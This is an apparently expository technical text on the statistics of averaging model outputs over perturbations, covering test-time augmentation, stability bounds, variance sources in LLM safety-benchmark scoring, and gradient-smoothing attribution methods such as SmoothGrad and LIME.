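f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + Σ fᵢeᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ

where fᵢ and fᵢⱼ are first and second derivatives at x. Each eᵢ averages to zero, and so does each product eᵢeⱼ unless i = j, when it averages to s². What remains is

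smoothing bias ≈ (s²/2) Σ fᵢᵢ

Friedman and Hall found the same term for bagging, except that theirs has the variance from resampling in place of the variance of the added noise. The term is zero where the function is linear, negative near a peak and positive near the bottom of a valley. Halving the standard deviation of the noise divides it by four. The sum runs over every input, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, so slight curvature in each can add up to a large shift.

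Many classifiers produce probabilities with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is an internal score. At z = 2 the probability is 0.881. If the perturbations move z with a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula predicts that the average probability will shift by −0.010, and at z = −2 by +0.010. Both shifts are towards 0.5. They move the average away from the model's original output, which may bring it closer to the truth if the model was overconfident but would make it worse if the model was underconfident. The typical single prompt was overconfident in every pairing of model and benchmark that Weng and colleagues tested.

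Crops and rewordings can also shift the mean, although the formula doesn't apply to them directly because they are not Gaussian noise. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) examined which predictions such a shift changes. The standard procedure in the paper averaged a fixed classifier's predictions over 30 versions of each photograph, combining two flips, five crops and three scales. Averaging nearly always raised overall accuracy. But for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on ImageNet photographs, a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed were wrong afterwards.

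Many of these errors had a consistent direction. Cropping and zooming enlarge small or off-centre objects, so the average favours them. For one photograph labelled "palace", the averaged prediction was "dome", and more crops of the same kind would only make that answer more certain. On a data set of flowers, cropping helped with roses, because petal texture survives in a crop, but hurt with bougainvilleas, because many crops cut out the white stamen that identifies them. The same perturbations can therefore reduce bias for some classes and increase it for others, which a rise in overall accuracy will conceal.

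### A fixed threshold with varying inputs

The Taylor formula does not hold where a model's output jumps. The threshold example from Bühlmann and Yu covers that case once the randomness is moved from the training data, where it was in bagging, to the input. Here, a trained classifier outputs 1 if a photograph's brightness is at or below a fixed cut-off, and 0 otherwise. Photographs of the same object vary in brightness from one shot to the next. We write this natural variation as σS, where S is a standard normal variable, and place the cut-off c standard deviations above the object's typical brightness.

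Someone now takes one photograph, makes B copies with independent noise of the same size σ, and averages the B verdicts. For a given photograph, each copy gets a 1 with probability p = Φ(c − S), which is the same expression as the bagged output. The average varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/B, and p itself varies from one photograph to the next. The total variance is

Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/B

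At the cut-off (c = 0), p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, and the expected value of p(1 − p) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. This gives

variance = 1/12 + 1/(6B)

With one noisy copy, the variance is 0.25, no lower than for the original photograph. Averaging five copies reduces it to 0.117, but it can't fall below 0.083 however many copies are averaged. This is because all the copies are made from one random shot, and a different shot would have produced a different average.

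One standard deviation from the cut-off (c = 1), averaging also lowers the mean verdict from 0.841 to 0.760. If the correct verdict is 1, the expected squared error is 0.159 for the original classifier, 0.24 for a single noisy copy, and about 0.14 for an average of five copies. An average needs at least three copies to have a lower error than the original photograph.

If the target is the classifier's output on the given photograph, using the original photograph gives no error. At c = 0, averaging over unlimited perturbed copies gives a mean squared error of 1/12 against that target. All of this error is smoothing bias, because the photograph is fixed and the average contains no noise.

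So far the added noise has matched the natural variation. If its standard deviation is instead k times that of the natural variation, the floor at the cut-off becomes arcsin(1/(1 + k²))/2π, and the mean verdict at c = 1 becomes Φ(1/√(1 + k²)).

| Added noise relative to natural variation | Lowest variance at the cut-off | Mean verdict at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.841 |
| Half | 0.148 | 0.814 |
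| Equal | 0.083 | 0.760 |
| Double | 0.032 | 0.673 |

Larger perturbations make the result more stable but move it further from the original model's behaviour. A similar trade-off applies to explanations. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit on how fast smoothed attributions can change with the input, and that limit loosens as the noise shrinks.

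### Perturbing around one input or sampling from a shared pool

The variance has a floor of 1/12 because the perturbations are centred on the observed input. With prompts, one can instead write down a pool of acceptable wordings and sample from it, regardless of which wording was used first. Everyone who samples from the same pool estimates the same m, so the variance is v/B, which falls to zero as B grows. If half the wordings in a pool lead to a verdict of 1, the average of five independent draws has a variance of 0.05, compared with 0.117 for five centred copies in the threshold example.

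Weng and colleagues' 15 prompts are a pool of this kind, because the same 15 apply to every image. If an evaluator uses all 15, the choice of prompt from the pool adds no variance. But another team might have written 15 different prompts with a different mean. The result therefore depends on who wrote the pool instead of on a single wording. This dependence is probably weaker, but a variance computed within the pool won't measure it.

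Some perturbations produce a fixed pool of inputs. For example, rotating a satellite image by quarter turns gives the same four versions whichever one you start from. Mathematicians call such a set an orbit. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) proves that if the transformations leave the distribution of inputs unchanged, averaging the output over each orbit keeps its mean across inputs the same and lowers its variance by exactly the average variance within orbits. This condition is plausible for rotations when an image has no natural "up".

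For instance, suppose a classifier scores the four rotations of one site 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and those of another site 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. The variance of all eight scores is 0.06, with 0.02 from variation within sites and 0.04 from variation between them. Averaging over each site's rotations leaves scores of 0.4 and 0.8, whose variance is 0.04. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same result to estimates of a model's average loss, where again only the variation within orbits disappears. In the classifier example, the variation between sites may not be an error, since one site may really contain what the classifier is meant to detect.

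Portraits don't satisfy the condition, because they are rarely taken upside down. Benchmark questions don't either, if models do better on the original wording than on paraphrases. Averaging then shifts the mean as well as reducing the variance.

### Deleting parts of the input at random

Soloff and colleagues' stability theorem for bagging carries over almost unchanged to a fixed model. The theorem is about removing training cases, but its proof treats the learning algorithm as a black box that takes a list and returns a bounded number. A fixed classifier also fits this description if the list is the n sentences of a prompt and the number is the classifier's score, between 0 and 1, for the sentences left after deletion. Averaging the score over random deletions is then subbagging with sentences in place of training cases, without any refitting.

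Soloff and colleagues don't apply their theorem to prompts, so extending it to prompts is an inference. Barber and Samworth (2026) give this inference strong support in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*. They prove a bound for any function with bounded output and any method of averaging over perturbed data, and they note that "data" can mean any input to the algorithm.

The argument is short if each sentence stays in with probability p, independently of the others. Let Y be the score on a random selection, so that the averaged score is E[Y]. Let Kᵢ be 1 if sentence i stays in and 0 if it drops out. If someone removes sentence i from the prompt before the averaging starts, the averaged score becomes E[Y | Kᵢ = 0]. The change is

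E[Y] − E[Y | Kᵢ = 0] = Cov(Y, Kᵢ)/(1 − p)

The Kᵢ are uncorrelated and each has variance p(1 − p), so the sum of the squared covariances can't exceed p(1 − p)Var(Y). A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. Combining these facts and dividing by the number of sentences gives

mean squared change ≤ p/(4n(1 − p))

A bounded score has only a limited amount of variance, and the sentences have to share it, so they can't all be influential.

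For 20 sentences and p = 1/2, the bound is 0.0125, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.11. At most four of the 20 sentences can move the average by 0.25 or more when removed. The classifier itself has no such guarantee, since removing any one sentence might flip its output. Deleting fewer sentences keeps the inputs more natural but weakens the guarantee, and at p = 0.9 the root-mean-square bound rises to 0.34.

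For safety, the most serious of the guarantee's limits is that it covers only the average sentence. Consider a prompt with one dangerous request among 19 harmless sentences, and a classifier that flags the prompt exactly when the request is present. With p = 1/2, averaging cuts the correct score of 1 to 0.5, and deleting the request drops it to 0. The bound allows this drop because the other 19 sentences have no influence. Soloff and colleagues show that, in the worst case, one item can have an effect as large as p. An attacker can choose which sentence to change, so a limit on the average sentence's effect gives little protection.

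As with bagging, the guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, and Barber and Samworth leave open how far an averaged output departs from the original one.

The bound above also assumes unlimited deletions. For a finite number B, Soloff and colleagues add √((2/B) ln(4/δ′)) to the change the guarantee allows, where δ′ is an extra share of items that may exceed it. With δ′ = 0.05, this adds 0.30 for 100 random deletions and 0.09 for 1,000. Scores only run from 0 to 1, so a guarantee based on 100 model calls is very weak, though the scores may be much more stable in practice.

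Some parts of a prompt, such as the instruction that sets the task, can't sensibly be deleted. Barber and Samworth's version allows each item its own probability of being kept. If the deletions are independent, the item with the highest probability sets the bound for the whole list, and an item that is always kept makes the bound infinite. Treating the instruction as part of the black box and deleting only from the remaining text avoids this problem.

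Other perturbations need their own bounds, and these can be much weaker. Barber and Samworth also consider adding Gaussian noise to protect against the corruption of a few input values. For an image with 150,528 values between −1 and 1, one of which is corrupted at random, noise with a standard deviation of 1 limits the mean squared change to about 0.0001 but would obscure most images. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the bound is about 15, which is too large to constrain a score between 0 and 1. For missing data, they find that limiting the mean squared change to about 1/λ requires deleting roughly λ times as much data as was likely to be missing already.

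Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, prove nearly the same bound for feature bagging, which fits a new model to each sampled subset of features, so no model has to handle missing features. By contrast, a fixed classifier receives a prompt with half its sentences missing, which may be unlike anything in its training data. The stability bound still holds, but there is much less reason to trust the scores being averaged.

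### Errors that remain

To see which errors a perturbation ensemble leaves in place, let the training run be random as well. The mean perturbed score m then varies from one trained model to another, and the expected squared error of the average has three terms:

squared bias + variance of m across training runs + (average v)/B

If these terms are 0.010, 0.030 and 0.020/B, the error is 0.060 with one random rewording and 0.041 when averaging over twenty. Adding more rewordings cannot bring it below 0.040. Bagging is meant to reduce the middle term, but perturbing one trained model's input generally doesn't reduce it.

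The threshold example is a partial exception, because moving the input past a fixed cut-off has the same effect as moving the cut-off past a fixed input. If retraining would shift the cut-off by about as much as the perturbations shift the input, then for an input at the typical cut-off, the variance across training runs is 1/12 for the average and 1/4 for a single verdict. Perturbing inputs can therefore imitate bagging when the error is a slightly misplaced boundary, but not when the error extends further than the perturbations reach, as when a moderation model has learned to give high risk scores to everything in a certain dialect.

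The clearest limit of averaging is that it can't correct errors the model makes on every version of an input. Bai and colleagues describe an idealised case in which each version is wrong independently with probability ε, so all B versions are wrong with probability ε^B. With an error rate of 20% and five versions, that would happen for only 0.03% of inputs. But a model could also have a 20% error rate because it always gets 15% of inputs wrong and has a small error rate on the rest. All five versions would then be wrong for at least 15% of inputs.

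For an input that the model usually gets wrong, a majority vote over rewordings makes a correct answer even less likely, as in Breiman's example. If the model is right on 30% of the rewordings, a vote over 15 independent ones is right only 5% of the time, and the wrong verdict will look very stable.

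## Finding where a score's instability comes from

Averaging over reworded prompts removes only the instability that wording causes. If a harmful-response rate varies mainly because judges disagree about what counts as harmful, averaging over twenty rewordings takes twenty times as much work and leaves the score about as uncertain as before. An evaluator therefore has to find out what makes the score vary before deciding what to average over.

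At least six choices lie behind a typical safety score.

| Source | What the evaluator varies to measure it |
|---|---|
| Test items | Which requests the model receives |
| Task wording | How each request is phrased |
| Response sampling | The random seed, with the same model and prompt |
| Judge identity | Which model grades the responses |
| Judge wording | How the grading instructions are phrased |
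| Scoring rule | How a response or verdict becomes a number, such as whether a partial answer counts as harmful |

To isolate one source, the evaluator varies it and keeps the other five fixed. The last three are easy to test because the evaluator can grade saved responses again with a new judge or rule. Any change in the score then can't come from the tested model.

### The variance of a crossed design

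Suppose an evaluator tests N items under K wordings and runs every item under every wording, which statisticians call a crossed design. Each result is then the sum of four parts:

result = overall mean + item effect + wording effect + interaction

The item effect is there because some requests draw harmful answers however they are phrased. The wording effect shifts all items together. The interaction is whatever is peculiar to one item under one wording. Let I, W and X be the variances of these three effects, and treat the effects as independent random draws. The average of all KN results contains N different item effects, K different wording effects and KN different interactions, so

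variance of the average = W/K + I/N + X/(KN)

The formula comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that measures how much a test score depends on the particular questions and examiners. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds terms to it for judges, sampling temperature and repeated calls.

Suppose the wording effect has a standard deviation of 0.06, so W = 0.0036, and suppose I = 0.09 and X = 0.04. These values would fit yes-or-no verdicts, about 16% of which are "harmful".

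| Wordings | Items | Model calls | Error from wording alone | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 0.060 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 9 | 400 | 3,600 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 9 | 3,600 | 32,400 | 0.020 | 0.021 |

With one wording, adding items cannot reduce the standard error below 0.06. Averaging over nine wordings reduces the part due to wording to 0.06/√9 = 0.02. With 3,600 calls in total, the standard error is 0.060 for one wording and 0.025 for nine.

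The usual standard error misses this because it uses only the spread across items. Under a single wording, it is √(0.13/400) = 0.018 for the first row and 0.006 for the second. The true error barely changes between those rows, so the reported interval shrinks around a value that may be far from the true one. Messing showed this effect in comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The target was the average over three AI judges and five prompts. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained that average only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, and more often with 100.

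A source that causes most of the variance in single scores may contribute little to the variance of their average, and a source that matters little in single scores may dominate the average. *CyclicJudge* (2026) measured both kinds of variance on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. The choice of scenario was the largest source of variance in a single score. But at the default setting, with one judge, differences in judges' overall strictness made up more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark result, because averaging over many scenarios reduces the variance due to scenarios but not the effect of the single judge's strictness.

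An evaluator can estimate W, I and X with a small crossed pilot, which runs each of N items under each of K wordings. The wording averages vary with variance W + X/N, and the item averages with variance I + X/K. The variance that remains after subtracting both sets of averages from the results gives X. If each item runs only once under each wording, X also includes the randomness of response sampling, and separating the two requires repeated runs.

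### Judge wording

Zhang's experiment, described at the start, isolates the wording of the judge's instructions, because a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4-6, used twelve prompts to grade the same saved answers from six models to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across these prompts. There were four types of prompt, which asked for a verdict claim by claim or on the whole answer, and did or didn't give the judge an expert persona. Each type had three phrasings. Changing the type moved average rates by only 2 to 3 points, while rephrasing within one type moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points.

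Even within this experiment, the best remedy depends on the model. More wordings would help most with DeepSeek V3, because its twelve rates have a standard deviation of 8.8 points, about four times the 2.2-point error from using only 400 items. For GPT-4.1, the standard deviation across wordings is 0.7 points and the error from the items is 1.0, so more items would help most.

Twelve prompts may also count as fewer than twelve independent draws. The third phrasing gave DeepSeek V3 the highest rate in all four types, averaging 36%, compared with 24% and 19% for the other two. Zhang notes that the third persona prompts call the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the first ones use "senior AI safety evaluator". If the prompts fall into groups like this, the K in the formula is closer to three than to twelve.

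Differences in judges and test items may explain why Messing's results seem to contradict Zhang's. Messing had three judges grade 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score, while judge identity contributed 43.8% and disagreement between judges over particular items contributed 16.7%. Another 12.4% came from wordings that affected one judge differently from another. An experiment with a single judge can't separate this last effect from a general effect of wording, so Zhang's swings would include both. The test items also differed. In Zhang's data, changing the wording of the judge's prompt moved the harmful rate by 39.6 points on copyright requests and by 5.4 points or less in every other category.

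A judge's random sampling seems to matter less than its instructions. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI judges agreed with a rule-based grader of software tool use. Raising one judge's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.3 to 1.0 changed agreement by at most 0.6 points. Replacing a free-form prompt with a structured one raised agreement by up to 6.5 points, although with another judge and model the structured prompt did slightly worse on hard tasks.

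### Response sampling

A model can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once over the twenty runs.

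Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token, didn't make the labels fully stable. Between 5% and 12% of prompts still changed label across seeds, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware are a likely cause, but some of the changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and for nine of those prompts the judge didn't give all five the same label.

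The scoring rule also affects instability. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label. The figure fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. The second rule is reasonable, and it removes more than half of the instability without any change in the responses.

These flips are a serious problem for anyone relying on a single verdict, but they have much less effect on the overall rate. If the verdicts on a fifth of the 876 prompts were independent fair coin flips, the standard deviation of the overall harmful rate would be √(0.2 × 0.25/876), or about 0.8 percentage points. A reworded judge prompt had a far larger effect in Zhang's experiment because it can move many verdicts in the same direction.

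In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each reasoning system 30 times on the same tasks. Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised the average scores but left the spread between runs as wide as before, so these changes did not address the source of the instability. In an arithmetic game, some of the systems searched through partial solutions and used a model to rate them. Replacing those ratings with exact ones raised the average score and narrowed the spread.

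### Judges and scoring rules

Published benchmarks usually change several of these things at once. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) combined the prompts from each of five harm benchmarks with the scorer from each, which gave 25 combinations. They generated one response per prompt from each of 13 open models and reused it for all five scorers. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 when they changed the scorer and 0.099 when they changed the prompt set.

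The scorer effect was larger for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. A "scorer" in their study combines a judge model, instructions, a scale and a threshold, so the result doesn't show which of these to vary. A new prompt set contains different requests, so the 0.099 doesn't measure the effect of rewording the same requests.

Some of the scorers clearly measure different things. ForbiddenQuestions' scorer, which counts almost anything resembling an answer as unsafe, marked 97% of the responses to its own prompts as unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the responses to the same prompts as unsafe. Their average, about 55%, estimates neither the share of responses that engage with the request nor the share that give dangerous detail. Averaging hides the fact that the evaluator has to choose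 a definition of "unsafe".

How much a strict judge matters also depends on whether one is estimating a single model's rate or the difference between two models' rates. If the judge adds the same amount to every model's rate, that amount cancels in the difference. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) makes this point about comparative safety scoring. In its experiments, differences between the tested models accounted for more variance than differences between the judges, though the judge's effect was far from negligible.

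The cancellation is only partial in Zhang's data. DeepSeek V3 had a higher harmful rate than GPT-4.1 under every prompt, but the gap ranged from 10 to 32 points. When models are closer together, even their order can change with the prompt. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 swapped places between at least two prompts in 84% of resamples of the test items. So the relevant variance for comparisons is the interaction between model and wording, which an evaluator can estimate only by testing several models in the pilot.

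### A flaw in the model or in the scoring

Researchers disagree about whether sensitivity to task wording is a property of language models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of this sensitivity comes from crude answer matching. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. A common way to score multiple-choice questions ignores what the model writes and takes the option it gives the highest probability. Scored this way, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When an AI judge compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.005.

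The choice of scoring rule clearly caused almost all of that swing. Averaging over the templates would have produced a stable score that was too low, because it mixes templates the rule handles well with others it handles badly. Messing reports a similar case on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Four prompts together accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

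But the average score can stay steady while individual answers change. People also checked a sample of the responses in Hua and colleagues' study, and for 27% of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 48%. In the formula, W was small but X was not. The AI judge was also given the correct answer, which made its task much easier than deciding whether a response is harmful. The study therefore gives little reason to expect AI judges to remove wording effects from safety scores.

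In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks after changing either the words or the sentence structure of the test material. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and new sentence structures lowered it by 1.64. On reading comprehension the two drops were closer, at 3.38 and 2.72 points. These results and those of Hua and colleagues can both be correct, despite the apparent conflict, because this study rewrote the questions, while Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and format around them.

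Some of the losses may still come from scoring. On the reading test, synonyms lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 5.1 points when only an exact match counted as correct, and by 1.9 points on a measure that gives partial credit for paraphrases. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller drop on the second is consistent with Hua and colleagues' argument.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute much of the instability to vague prompts. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20% to 30% across ten minimal prompts, and by 2% to 3% across ten that stated the task and the permitted answers. However, clear instructions lowered accuracy for every model on a news-classification task.

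These explanations don't cover typing errors, which change neither the instructions nor the answer format. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, odd spacing and similar changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful change of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. So some of the sensitivity does come from the models, though Claude Opus 4.5 is much less sensitive to fluent paraphrases than the most dramatic results suggest.

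Romanou and colleagues also report that such changes account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. That figure combines W, X and response sampling, because it covers all variation within an item. In the worked example, W and X together make up a third of the variance of a single result, but over nine tenths of that third is interaction, which shrinks as items are added. So a large share doesn't by itself show that the benchmark score is unstable.

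### Checking that a rewording keeps its meaning

All of this assumes that the rewordings ask the same thing, but one of Kostić and colleagues' examples does not. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". In the version with synonyms, the answer became "Ladder of necessities" and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit", although Kostić and colleagues had told the rewriting model to keep technical terms. The original tests whether the model knows the theory's name, while the reworded version tests whether it can recognise the theory without that name. It is unclear how much of the 7.72-point loss comes from such items, so the 1.64-point loss from changing sentence structure, which left the words alone, is the safer estimate of sensitivity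 to form.

If a pool of wordings contains mistakes like this, averaging gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Suppose six of nine judge prompts test whether a response is dangerous and give a rate of 12%, while the other three mistakenly test whether it is offensive and give a rate of 24%. The average is 16%, four percentage points above the rate for the question the evaluator meant to ask.

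Romanou and colleagues checked whether their changes preserved the expected answer and all the information needed to reach it. An AI judge examined 100 cases for each combination of benchmark and type of change, and three experts also labelled 35 cases for each of the riskiest types. Overall, 99.8% of the cases passed. This strongly supports large effects, such as the 6.5-point loss from typos, but the support is weaker for small ones. A combination with no failures in 100 cases could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%, which is more than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.4-point loss from paraphrasing.

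Safety judgements often have no answer key, so deciding which prompts can be pooled means comparing their instructions. Messing requires all prompt variants to share the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Zhang's claim-by-claim prompts should not be pooled with the others by this standard, because they count a response as harmful if any single claim in it is harmful. The three phrasings within each prompt type appear to meet the standard, yet they produced most of the variation in scores.

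Whoever approves the wordings should do so before seeing any scores, because discarding a phrasing like Zhang's third one for having scores that are out of line would remove the variation the evaluator is trying to measure. A more direct way to test whether two wordings are equivalent is to give each one to a different randomly chosen group of people and have both groups label the same responses. If the groups' harmful rates differ by about as much as the AI judge's, the wordings mean different things and their scores shouldn't be averaged. If only the judge's rate changes, the instability comes from the judge.

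## Averaging the feature attributions of a fixed model

Attribution methods can be unstable because they sample randomly or because they are sensitive to small changes in the input. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to randomly altered copies of the input, and *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows that two runs on the same image can produce different maps. A network's gradient is the same in every run, but it can change sharply when the image changes slightly. Taking more samples makes LIME's estimate more precise without changing the quantity being estimated, whereas averaging gradients over noisy images measures a different quantity from the original gradient.

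### What SmoothGrad estimates

SmoothGrad averages the gradient of f, a network's score for one class, over n noisy copies of an image x. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s and is drawn independently for every pixel value.

The idea came from an observation in the original *SmoothGrad* paper. The gradient for a single pixel fluctuated widely along a short path between two images that look identical to a person, even though the network classified every image on the path correctly. The paper conjectured that these fluctuations are "essentially meaningless", but also allowed that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might be central to the network's decision.

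Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, work out what the average converges to. Let fₛ(x) = E[f(x + e)] be the smoothed model, whose output is the average of f over the noise e. Averaging and differentiating can trade places, so

E[∇f(x + e)] = ∇fₛ(x)

SmoothGrad is therefore an unbiased estimate of ∇fₛ, the gradient of the smoothed model. Averaging more copies brings the estimate closer to ∇fₛ, but getting closer to the original model's gradient, ∇f, requires a smaller s.

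The average of the gradients can differ from the gradient of the averaged output if the model's output jumps. A classifier that outputs 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns zero. The smoothed version of that classifier has a slope of about −2 at the cut-off when s = 0.2. The two quantities are equal for most image networks, which have kinks but no jumps.

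### One gradient and four targets

For example, the single-input model f(x) = sin x + 0.1 sin 10x is a slow wave plus a small ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.1. Its gradient is cos x + cos 10x, which equals 2 at x = 0. Half of that comes from the ripple, because differentiation multiplies the height of each wave by its frequency.

Averaging cos kx over Gaussian input noise with standard deviation s multiplies it by exp(−k²s²/2). With s = 0.2, the slow part (k = 1) keeps 98% of its size and the ripple (k = 10) keeps 13.5%. The average gradient at 0 is therefore 0.980 + 0.135, or about 1.12.

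*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes this as a pair of filters. The gradient amplifies high frequencies and the noise suppresses them, so a band in the middle gets through. For waves of equal height, the signed average is largest at frequency k = 1/s. "Frequency" here means how quickly the output changes as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the detail in the picture is.

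Whether 2 or 1.12 is the better answer depends on the target.

| Target | Value | Error of the raw gradient | Bias of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at exactly x = 0 | 2.00 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Slope of the smoothed model | 1.12 | +0.88 | 0 |
| Slope of the slow wave alone | 1.00 | +1.00 | +0.12 |
| Change per unit as x goes from 0 to 0.5 | 0.77 | +1.23 | +0.35 |

The raw gradient is the right guide to how a tiny change in the input would affect this output. For a change of 0.5, the smoothed slope is a better guide, though not a good one. The slow wave is the right target only if the ripple is an accident of training that the explanation should ignore, and we can't determine that from the gradients alone.

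In this example, a single noisy gradient has a standard deviation of 0.71, and an average of 50 has a standard error of 0.10. The raw gradient of a fixed input has no variance, so here too any lasting improvement must come from reducing bias. Averaging cancels the added noise. It also shrinks the ripple, which is a fixed property of the model, because the noisy copies spread across its peaks and troughs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* attributes the clearer maps to the added noise and the gradient noise cancelling out, but what it calls gradient noise is this fixed ripple.

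SmoothGrad does reduce variance when the exact input is random, as when a camera takes a slightly different photograph each time. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere within one period of the ripple, the ripple's contribution to the raw gradient has a variance of 0.5, which smoothing reduces to 0.009.

How far the smoothed model departs from the original also depends on the network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) compared the average spatial frequency of attribution maps before and after smoothing. For a small network with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero, SmoothGrad lowered the frequency from 0.390 to 0.286. For a vision transformer, the frequency barely changed, from 0.222 to 0.221. When they trained the small network with a smoother activation, its raw gradients already averaged 0.202, and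 SmoothGrad had little left to remove. Changing the activation gives a clean map without a surrogate, but it requires training a different model, so it doesn't help someone who must explain one already in use. The measure is only a proxy, since two different maps can have the same average frequency.

### Absolute and squared gradients

The original paper displayed the absolute values of gradients for photographs because they gave clearer pictures. It suggested that a gradient's sign depends on context, and is negative for a dark ball on a bright background but positive for a white ball on a dark one.

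Taking the absolute value after averaging adds only a finite-sample bias. If the standard error is 0.10, a pixel whose true average is zero will get a value of about 0.08, and this excess disappears as n grows. Taking the absolute value before averaging changes the quantity being estimated. Positive and negative slopes no longer cancel, so the result is not the gradient of the smoothed model. For the ripple alone at x = 0 with s = 0.2, the signed average is 0.14, but the average absolute gradient is 0.64 and stays there for any larger amount of noise.

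Squaring first has a similar effect, and here the difference is exact. If G is the gradient for a random noisy copy,

E[G²] = (E[G])² + Var(G)

In the full example, the mean squared gradient is 1.75, of which 0.50 is variance. Averaging squared gradients therefore gives a pixel credit for having an unstable gradient, which signed averaging is meant to suppress. This may be useful for finding which pixels affect the model's output in either direction.

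Mehrpanah and colleagues derive a formula in which noise also filters high frequencies out of squared gradients. The ripple doesn't behave that way, since its mean square falls from 1 to 0.5 and then stays there. Squaring still helped in their experiments, improving SmoothGrad's score in a deletion test on ImageNet from 0.179 to 0.157. The test removes the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks the model's confidence, so lower scores are better.

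### Sampled Shapley values and LIME

A Shapley value measures a feature's effect by adding features to an empty input one at a time and averaging the change that feature causes over every possible order. Suppose a spam filter gives an empty message a score of 0.1, adds 0.5 for the word "free", and adds 0.3 for a link only if "free" is also present. A message containing both gets 0.9. The link contributes 0.3 if it is added after "free" and nothing if it is added first, so its Shapley value is 0.15, and the value for "free" is 0.65.

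Twenty features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so software usually samples orders at random. In the toy filter, one random order gives the link either 0 or 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Averaging 100 orders reduces the standard deviation to 0.015. The message never changes, and the target is the average over all orders, so the estimate is unbiased at every sample size, and sampling more orders reduces only its Monte Carlo variance.

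LIME's random error also falls with more samples, but its limit needs more care. Agarwal and colleagues studied a simplified version that adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits an ordinary linear model to the outputs. They proved that it has the same expected value as SmoothGrad. With one input, that value is

Cov(e, f(x + e))/s²

which is 1.12 in the sine example. Extra samples therefore make this version of LIME more precise about the smoothed model, and its difference from the raw gradient remains. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works where gradients are unavailable, but the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy has an additional factor equal to the number of features. In their experiments both methods converged with far fewer samples than the theory requires, and SmoothGrad needed fewer than LIME.

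The original LIME also allows a selection step, which keeps the K strongest features and sets the attributions of the rest to zero. This creates a bias that depends on the sample size. If K is 5, the feature that truly ranks sixth will sometimes be selected when there are few samples, but almost never when there are many.

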